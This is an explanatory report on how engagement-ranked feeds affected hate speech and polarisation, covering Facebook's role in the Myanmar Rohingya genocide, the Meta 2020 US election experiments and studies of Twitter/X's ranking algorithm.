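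Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shopkeepers often set up the customer's account. Many users didn't know how to use a browser or open an email account. Government departments had Facebook pages even when they had no website, so official announcements could appear in the same feed as rumours about neighbours. BSR also found benefits. People could criticise officials and get problems with public services fixed, and activists relied on Facebook to organise peaceful protests.

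In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police stations, the security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson in Rakhine State. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Its judgment includes an estimate of 10,000 deaths and a finding that 392 villages were wholly or partly burned, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026).

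### Warnings and reviewers

Local civil society organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. By 2014 the American broadcaster PRI was reporting on a link between rumours on social media and communal violence. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Facebook staff admitted in mid-2014 that they had one Burmese-speaking reviewer working on Myanmar, based in Dublin. Facebook had no office or staff in Myanmar.

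The warnings continued, and local groups did much of the work of finding dangerous posts. One person told BSR that it felt as if Facebook had "outsourced the job to us". Another said that people had called for action for four years, and that Facebook started to take real action only after a letter from civil society organisations attracted attention.

Facebook has never disclosed how many Burmese-speaking reviewers it had during the killings of 2017. The first detailed figures are from 2018. The latest of these appear in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), a post by Facebook product policy manager Alex Warofka.

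| Period | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Hate speech Facebook acted on that it had found itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 1 | No figure |
| October to December 2017 | Not disclosed | 13% |
| Mid-2018 | 60 (August) | 52% (April to June) |
| Autumn 2018 | 99 (November) | 63% (July to September) |

With 99 reviewers for 20 million users, each reviewer covered about 200,000 users. Worldwide, Facebook was expanding its content review team to 20,000 for a little over two billion users, or one reviewer for every 100,000. Even after the expansion, Myanmar seems to have had about half as many reviewers per user as the worldwide average, though the comparison is rough because the worldwide team included specialists who worked on many countries.

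The percentages in the last column are easy to misread. They count only posts that Facebook eventually acted on:

share found by Facebook = posts it found / (posts it found + posts users reported)

Between July and September 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 posts and comments for hate speech. It found about 40,300 of them itself (63 per cent) and learned of the other 23,700 from users. That percentage leaves out hateful posts that Facebook missed and nobody reported, so the posts it found could be a small fraction of the hate speech on the site. The 13 per cent it found itself at the end of 2017 is more informative, because Facebook still depended on users' complaints for almost nine in ten of the hateful posts it acted on in the months after the military campaign began.

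### Software that could not read Burmese

One reason for the low figure was that most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that does not follow the Unicode standard. Computers store letters as numbers, and Unicode is the international standard for which number stands for which letter. Zawgyi gives some of the same numbers to different characters, so a classifier trained on Unicode text could not correctly process much of a Zawgyi post unless another program converted it first. Warofka wrote that Myanmar was the only country with a significant online presence that had not standardised on Unicode, and that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report.

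People BSR interviewed also doubted that software could learn Burmese well from the small amount of text available in both Burmese and English. Support for the country's other languages, such as Shan and Karen, was even weaker.

Facebook could still rank posts by predicted engagement, because it could measure clicks in any language. It could therefore rank Burmese posts for years before it had software that could recognise a call to violence in Burmese. The ranking extended to new countries almost automatically, but someone had to build each safeguard for the local language.

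The same gap made it hard to test the ranking for harm. Facebook could easily measure whether people in Myanmar clicked more after a change to the feed, but to find out whether the change also spread more hate speech, it would have needed a reliable way to count hate speech in Burmese. In October 2018, more than a year after the killings began, BSR was still recommending that Facebook research how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar. Warofka replied that the company was working with partners to analyse how potentially harmful content spread, using tools such as CrowdTangle, which tracks public posts.

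Facebook's rules also assumed conditions that Myanmar didn't have, such as the rule of law. The company generally dealt with misinformation by placing it lower in the feed. It didn't change its policy on violence until July 2018, when it made false posts easier to delete if they might contribute to physical harm.

### The UN mission

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission examined hate speech and abuses since 2011 in three of Myanmar's states. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018).

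The mission used weaker words in its report that August, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" (Opinio Juris, *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, 2018). Euronews (2018) reported that the investigators had collected hundreds of accounts of crimes including gang rape, the burning of villages and the killing of children. They named the army's commander-in-chief and five other generals as the main alleged perpetrators, and accused the civilian government of allowing hate speech to thrive.

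This is strong evidence about the crimes and about the hatred on Facebook, but weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because Facebook would have been useful for spreading hate even with a chronological feed. In a passage that Amnesty International quotes, the mission also called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

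### BSR and Facebook's admission

BSR carried out its assessment between May and September 2018. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment was not an audit, and BSR did not judge how effectively Facebook had applied its policies.

BSR used the UN's principles for business, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and only being linked to it through a company's products. A company that contributes to a harm should stop doing so, but one that is only linked to it has more freedom to decide what to do. BSR concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to the threats to people's safety from hate speech and incitement, through users who broke its rules, but had not caused or contributed to them.

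That conclusion depends on treating the harm as a failure to find and remove other people's posts. In the same assessment, BSR found that Facebook did contribute to violations of free expression when it deleted posts by mistake, because the deletion was the company's own act. Ranking a post near the top of someone's feed is also the company's own act. If the ranking gave incitement a larger audience, BSR's reasoning about mistaken deletions would seem to put Facebook in the "contributed" category for violence too. BSR described the News Feed as algorithmically ranked but did not take the ranking into account in its finding on responsibility for violence.

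Facebook published the assessment in November 2018. Warofka wrote that before that year "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. Newspapers reported this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and objected that it gave a different picture from the news reports. Facebook had admitted to weak safeguards against misuse by others, but not that its own software had promoted the hatred.

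### Amnesty's case against the ranking

Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. Under the UN principles, Meta would therefore owe the survivors a remedy. Amnesty argued that the algorithms had intensified discrimination that already existed and had substantially increased the risk of mass violence.

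Amnesty International also argued that Meta "knew or should have known" what its algorithms were doing. "Should have known" is easier to support. Local groups had warned the company about hate speech for five years before the 2017 campaign, and in 2016 one of its own researchers had reported that its recommendations were helping extremist groups in Germany to grow. A careful company could have inferred from these warnings that its algorithms might be spreading hatred in Myanmar. Showing that managers knew the ranking was doing so would require internal evidence about Myanmar from before the killings.

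According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta had long given a different account, in which malicious people misused a neutral platform and the company failed to moderate them adequately. Both accounts accept that moderation was inadequate, but they disagree about whether the platform was neutral.

### Four possible causes

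Deliberate propaganda by the army is very well documented. A New York Times investigation from October 2018, summarised by Transcend, found that the military had used Facebook for years to spread hateful and false posts. Facebook's own actions support this. In August 2018, a year after the campaign against the Rohingya began, it removed 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, and banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief. Some of the pages had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the army's messages. Facebook could examine the accounts behind the pages, so its evidence about who ran them is better than an outsider's.

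Ordinary people also passed hatred on, though nobody seems to have counted how often. BSR reported that most users shared a post by copying its text into a new one instead of pressing the "share" button. Deleting the original would therefore leave the copies in place, and Facebook's records of reshares would miss most of the sharing. Rumours also travelled through Messenger and secret groups. Viber, a separate messaging app, had about 25 million users in Myanmar in 2016. Private messages are not ranked, so some of the spread would have happened whatever formula Facebook used for its feed.

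There is also strong evidence that Facebook's moderation was weak, since the company has admitted it and its own figures support this. It is harder to say how much violence better moderation would have prevented.

The role of ranking in Myanmar is mostly inferred. Facebook ordered its feed by predicted engagement, and its researchers later found that harmful posts elsewhere drew unusually many angry reactions and reshares. Myanmar was probably no exception. (The January 2018 change to the feed came too late to have contributed to the killings of 2017.) But a chronological feed might also have been full of hatred, because the army's pages, nationalist monks and celebrities had large followings. Without a comparison between the two feeds, nobody can say whether ranking doubled people's exposure to anti-Rohingya posts or increased it by a few per cent.

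Facebook's later decisions suggest that it thought the ranking mattered. In November 2018 Warofka announced that in Myanmar the company would reduce the distribution of graphic or dehumanising material while reviewers examined it, to try to lower the risk of violence. It also planned to show people fewer posts from users and pages that published sensational content. These measures make sense only if wide distribution adds to the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral platform. However, they reflect what the company believed in 2018 and are only weak evidence of what the feed did in 2017.

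The four causes also can't be treated as shares of the blame that add up to 100%, because a single view of a post can depend on more than one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anti-Rohingya posts received 100 views in one village, and would have received 40 without the army's pages, 70 without engagement-based ranking, and 20 with competent moderation. The army's pages then account for 60 of the views, the ranking for 30 and weak moderation for 80, a total of 170. Strong evidence of military propaganda therefore does not rule out that the ranking contributed, and Facebook's admission about moderation does not establish how much it did.

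Even complete data on who saw which posts would not show whether reading them led people to kill. Soldiers carried out much of the violence, and an army can give orders without Facebook. Facebook more plausibly influenced the civilians who joined in, or the wider public that accepted the campaign. Asianet Newsable's *ICJ Holds Myanmar Responsible For Genocide Against Rohingya People* reports that the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces, but had not directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit it. Live Law's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, though most of those decades came before Facebook.

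### Lawsuits and claims for remedy

Rohingya refugees in the United States sued Meta in 2021 for at least $150 billion. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they alleged that Meta had arranged with telephone companies to install Facebook on new phones, and had adjusted its algorithms to "boost" negative content and so increase engagement and advertising revenue. Meta replied that it was immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users publish.

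The district court dismissed the case, let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and then dismissed it again because they had sued too late, according to Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on different grounds on 28 April 2026. Judge Nelson's opinion in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) held that Section 230 barred the claims, even though the plaintiffs had complained about Facebook's design as well as its users' posts. The court also rejected the plaintiffs' request to apply foreign law instead of Section 230, according to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*.

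The judges seem to have been uneasy about the law they were applying. Goldman (2026), a law professor, pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the lower court had not mentioned Section 230. Goldman thought the facts were a straightforward case for immunity and objected to the panel's criticism of the statute.

The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The ruling still appeared to stand on 3 November, when the Ninth Circuit cited one of the ruling's concurring opinions in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a sex-trafficking case against Meta. The judges again held that a plaintiff cannot avoid Section 230 by directing a claim at the algorithms that recommend connections between users.

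Because the Rohingya case ended before trial, no American court has examined whether the ranking contributed to the violence. A trial would probably have given the plaintiffs access to Facebook's records, which are the most likely source of the missing comparison. In August 2020 Facebook said it had begun giving data it had preserved in 2018 to a UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar. Amnesty International notes that others have accused the company of withholding evidence from international tribunals.

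Amnesty International reported that by 2022 Meta had provided no effective remedy to Rohingya communities, and that donors had funded only 1.6 per cent of the $70.5 million needed that year for Rohingya education. The 2026 judgment orders Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya, with the amount to be settled later. Meta was not a party to the case and owes nothing under the judgment.

The day before the ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called on platforms not to repeat the failures that had enabled hatred of the Rohingya. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) warned that similar hate speech was surging in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, while social media companies were cutting back on moderation.

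## The Facebook and Instagram experiments in the 2020 US election

The comparison missing for Myanmar exists for the United States. In the autumn of 2020, thousands of Americans let Facebook or Instagram, which the same company owns, alter their feeds for three months, and answered surveys about their politics. Some got a chronological feed, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from sources that shared their political leanings. Their feeds changed a good deal, but the surveys detected almost no change in their political views.

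### Who controlled what

The experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Natalie Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. Meta could not veto their choices. The supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the project, sets out the terms. Meta paid for recruitment and data collection but did not pay the academics for their work. Nine of the 19 academics on that paper declared that they had received research grants from Meta at some time.

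Meta collected records of what people saw and did, and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw records into usable tables. The academics checked that code and worked inside Meta's systems on data without identifying details. They also drafted the papers, and a few named academics had the final say on each one.

Before they had the data, the researchers filed a plan for each paper with an outside registry, listing the outcomes they would test. This kept them from trying dozens of survey questions and reporting only those with interesting answers. Meta could reject a plan on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but it could not block a paper because of its findings. Registration doesn't address the choice of experiments, though, or changes the company makes to its feed in the meantime.

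Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project throughout, said in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and not a model for future work. One of his reasons, according to UW–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, was that Meta held all the data and supplied only certain kinds.

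Wagner also reported that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to get those papers finished first (UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). That may explain why the public heard about null results first, but not why the results were null. The project's later experiments have also mostly found null results.

### Three changes to the feed

Facebook advertised the research at the top of people's feeds, and about 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, according to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Participants in the control group, whose feeds stayed the same, spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly. Changes to the other participants' feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, with two surveys beforehand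 and three during the experiment.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the chronological feed in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* Their sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services, and some of them moved to TikTok and YouTube. Compared with Facebook's usual ranking, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and reduced the share of uncivil content by almost half.

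The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It also did not significantly change how far apart people stood on issues, what they knew about the election, or whether they said they had voted.

In a second experiment, also led by Guess, a random group from a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts. Prithvi Iyer's figures imply that these people spent about 5 per cent less time on Facebook. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. Their polarisation stayed the same. They knew less about recent news, even though Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation to be unusually common among reshares. Guess's explanation is that reshares do spread misinformation, but more of them come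 from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them all removes more good information than bad.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 Facebook users. An internal Facebook model gave every user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. For half the participants, the software ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own side lower in the feed, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. The demotion was as strong as it could be without leaving some people with a nearly empty feed. Participants in this group saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group.

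The three experiments had these effects on the make-up of the Facebook feed:

| Feed | From like-minded sources | From sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Even without ranking by engagement, almost half of what people saw came from politically like-minded sources. Most of the like-mindedness on Facebook therefore seems to come from whom people befriend and follow, and the ranking adds a little. About one in five American adults on Facebook got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, which is fewer than talk of "echo chambers" suggests. For the median user, only about 7 per cent of the feed was political.

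In the third experiment, participants became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change to their feeds. They saw slightly less uncivil content and misinformation, but there was no detectable change in any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 55th place. The researchers also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people who had seen the most like-minded content, and found none that were significant.

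### Who sees which news

The fourth of the first group of papers, by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), was not an experiment. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* covers 208 million American users and about 640,000 links to political news, each shared more than 100 times around the election. For each link, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it, and those who clicked on it or reacted. They measured how separate the two political audiences were:

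segregation = conservative share of the audience for what conservatives saw − conservative share of the audience for what liberals saw

If the average conservative saw links whose audience was 70 per cent conservative, and the average liberal saw links whose audience was 35 per cent conservative, the index would be the difference, 0.35. The researchers found about that level for news sites. The audiences were more separate in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and more separate still in what they reacted to. Most misinformation had a conservative audience.

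Ranking probably contributes to the first of those steps, but so do how often people open Facebook and whose posts are available to show them, and the data can't separate these effects. Pages and groups were much more segregated than friends, which Prithvi Iyer's summary attributes to people choosing them for their politics. That is probably mostly right, but Facebook's software had also been suggesting groups to join, so these choices were not entirely independent of a recommender.

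### Later experiments from the project

In 2024 the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues published an experiment that tested the effect of keeping people off Facebook or Instagram altogether, rather than changing their feeds. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter received $150 to stay off the service for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. Turnout changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of current news. They seemed slightly better at recognising misinformation, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

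Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Neither result was significant after the same correction, and the researchers rightly did not claim an effect. However, these results do not rule one out. For Facebook, plausible values ranged from almost no effect to a fall of 0.062. A 2025 paper from the same experiment reported that people who left Facebook were in a slightly better mood, by 0.060 standard deviations.

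Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks and again found no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. This may be because campaigns showed the advertisements mainly to their own supporters and, Allcott and colleagues found, used almost half of the presidential ones to ask for money.

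In the newest experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut by about 70 per cent the content people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. No measured attitude or belief changed, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, examined the experiment's details in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Untrustworthy sources made up only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. Misleading posts that nobody checked stayed in both groups' feeds.

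The small dose weakens the test, but it also shows that typical users hardly see these sources, so removing them cannot do much for those users. The people to worry about are the most exposed 2.5 per cent, for whom such sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. That is almost six million of the service's 231 million American adults. The experiment found no effect among heavy consumers either, but its estimates for them are less precise.

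### The emergency measures

Facebook altered its normal feed during part of the experiment. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after 3 November.

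The size of the problem can be estimated roughly. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Set the chronological feed at 100, and suppose that the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24 per cent throughout:

ranked feed during the experiment = 100 × (1 − 0.409) = 59

ranked feed without the emergency changes = 59 / (1 − 0.24) = 78

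On these figures, the everyday ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but 22 per cent less instead of 41. The true correction may be smaller, because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and only 50 of the experiment's 91 days fell after 3 November. It could also be larger, because election falsehoods were probably surging at the time. If so, the measures had a greater effect than the 24 per cent fall.

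The objection weakens the findings on attitudes less. The emergency changes seem to have widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and even the wider gap did not affect people's views. However, nobody has published what most of the 63 changes did. If they also made the ranked feed less divisive, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked feed and could have missed an effect of the usual one.

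Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. It is less clear who told whom about the changes. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, while Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming (Courthouse News). Another paper from the project, published in December 2024, examined the period and found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. The fall came at about the time the measures began, so Facebook could apparently reduce such content quickly when it wanted to.

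### Three months late in a campaign

Ravi Iyer, who had spent more than four years at Facebook working on its social effects, and the psychologist Juliana Schroeder objected to what the experiments measured. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023), they argued that opinions about important matters are stable, and that altering one source of information for a few months rarely changes them. Facebook had likewise found in a larger internal study that big changes to the ranking had no effect on general measures of well-being. Iyer and Schroeder preferred to ask people about particular bad experiences with content, because the answers respond more readily to such changes.

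Nyhan and colleagues largely agree about the difficulty, and say that views may be especially hard to change in a contentious presidential election. But the short period cannot be the whole explanation. An independent experiment on X during the 2024 campaign changed how much hostile partisan material people saw and found a change in polarisation within ten days, according to Science Media Centre España. The Facebook experiments selected posts by date, source or whether somebody had reshared them, which is a cruder way to reach the posts most likely to affect polarisation than selecting them for hostility, as the X experiment did.

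Most participants had also used Facebook for years, so the ranking may already have affected them before the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether results differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign that they did. This only partly addresses the problem, since even recent members lived among people who had used Facebook for a decade. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. They note that increasing it might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them less polarised. On X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off.

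The experiments were also limited because they changed the feeds of individuals. As Guess and colleagues acknowledged, a participant with a chronological feed still had friends with ranked ones, and what those friends shared depended partly on what the ranking had shown them. Both groups also read posts that publishers and politicians had written for the usual ranking. As Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a null result on readers is compatible with a large effect on what people publish.

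### How much the null results rule out

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, academics who produced the studies disagreed with how Meta presented them. Taken literally, Clegg's claim is hard to dispute, because few critics think Facebook is the only cause of polarisation.

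The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the feed quickly makes the average American much more partisan. They are also evidence against the popular remedy of giving everyone a chronological feed for the length of a campaign. That would probably not make Americans less hostile to the other party, and it would show them more unreliable sources.

They say much less about slow effects. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Suppose, implausibly, that Facebook's ranking were now responsible for all of that growth, and that its effect built up evenly. Protecting someone from it for three months would then make a difference of

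0.021 × 3/12 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations

The smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect in their sample was 0.019, more than three times the effect expected if Facebook were driving the whole national trend. Their experiment could therefore have missed Facebook's influence even in that case. It would have detected a larger effect, such as one that wore off quickly once the feed changed, but it found none.

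As in the YouTube experiments, an average can hide a strong effect on a few people, or opposite effects that cancel out. In the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, strong Democrats who left became more polarised, while strong Republicans seemed to become less so.

The results are also getting old. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off experiments on platforms decays quickly because the platforms keep changing. Tucker, who helped to lead the Meta project, has since written with Jenny Allen that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings (*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Such a change has already affected the experiment on untrustworthy sources, which relied on Meta's American fact-checkers. Meta ended that programme in April 2025, so nobody could now repeat the experiment in the same form in the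 United States.

All the participants were Americans, who had two familiar parties and plenty of other sources of news. The results are a particularly poor guide to a country like Myanmar, where people first came online through Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues call for the same tests in other countries.

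## The ranked feed on Twitter and X

In the Facebook experiments, researchers could only take the ranking away from people who had used it for years. They could run more kinds of tests on Twitter, because some of its users had never had a ranked feed and others had turned it off. Researchers have studied Twitter's ranking both while it was a public company, which introduced the ranking in 2016, and after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. In both periods, the ranking boosted right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. An experiment in 2023 also found that turning the ranking on changed some of people's political opinions.

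### The 2016 timeline and the users left off it

Twitter originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2015 it added a "while you're away" feature for posts they might have missed, according to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*. The following year it began ranking the whole home timeline, using a machine-learning model that estimated how relevant each tweet was to each user. The timeline could then show an old tweet above a new one and include a few from accounts the user did not follow. The stated aim was relevance, but Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own experiments the ranked timeline also made people spend more time on the service.

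Twitter left a randomly chosen 1 per cent of its users worldwide on the chronological timeline. It originally compared this holdout group with other users to improve the ranking. By 2020 the group included nearly two million daily users, and researchers could use it to study the ranking's political effects.

### The mainstream right's advantage

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared the holdout group with a sample of 4 per cent of other users. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and measured how many people in each group came across them:

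amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of holdout users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 5 per cent of the holdout group and 10 per cent of the ranked group, their amplification was 100 per cent.

The ranking amplified every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Being in power does not explain the right's advantage, since the Conservatives governed Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

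Huszár and colleagues found no link between a politician's individual amplification and their party. The two results can both be true because the audiences of different politicians overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 10 people in a chronological feed and 20 people in a ranked one, an amplification of 100 per cent each. If they reach the same 20 people in the ranked feed, the party's amplification is also 100 per cent. If they reach two separate sets of 20, the party reaches 40 people and its amplification is 300 per cent. The right's advantage may therefore have come from the ranking spreading its politicians across a wider public, without favouring any one of them.

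Huszár and colleagues did not know why the right gained more, but suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. If right-wing politicians wrote tweets that drew more engagement, a system with no information about party would still have promoted those tweets. The researchers also thought their figures were probably too low, because people in the holdout group saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had retweeted.

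The advantage was an average over many users, and the ranking affected individual users differently. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, collected feeds from volunteers. For the 51 far-left volunteers, the ranking amplified the far-left accounts they followed by about 22 per cent (error range 5 to 43 per cent). A recommender can thus help the right overall while showing left-wing users more from left-wing accounts.

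### Hostile tweets, and what users wanted

Huszár and colleagues measured whose tweets spread but not their content. Milli and colleagues studied content in February 2023, four months after Musk bought the company. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order. For political tweets, they said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

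The ranked feed contained more hostility towards the other side than the chronological feed (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading tweets the ranking selected, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

Participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed (0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (−0.18). Since tweets from the two feeds appeared mixed together, the lower ratings for political tweets are unlikely to reflect a general dislike of algorithms.

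Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to object to hostility mainly when they are its target, so asking them what they want would not necessarily produce a more civil feed. However, the new feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform could search a much larger pool for polite ones.

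The study recorded people's immediate reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may have faded by the next day. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Replies

Epstein and colleagues found a related mismatch, between the values that people report and the posts that X's ranking favours, in feeds they collected from 715 Americans in September and October 2024. Their questionnaire covered 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. In an article carried by Stuff, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. That might partly explain why the mismatch was worse for Democrats, although Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know the reason (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).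 There may have been more right-wing posts on X, or Democrats may have been more inclined to argue with posts they disliked.

The researchers suggest that this happens because people often reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm counts each reply as a sign of interest. According to 404 Media, replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the interactions in the data, so this explanation depends on a small share of the interactions.

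X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave better evidence in his response to the study in August 2026. He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more". He said that in July X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for the reduction, but he had no obvious reason to invent the problem. Facebook's researchers had described the same problem in 2019.

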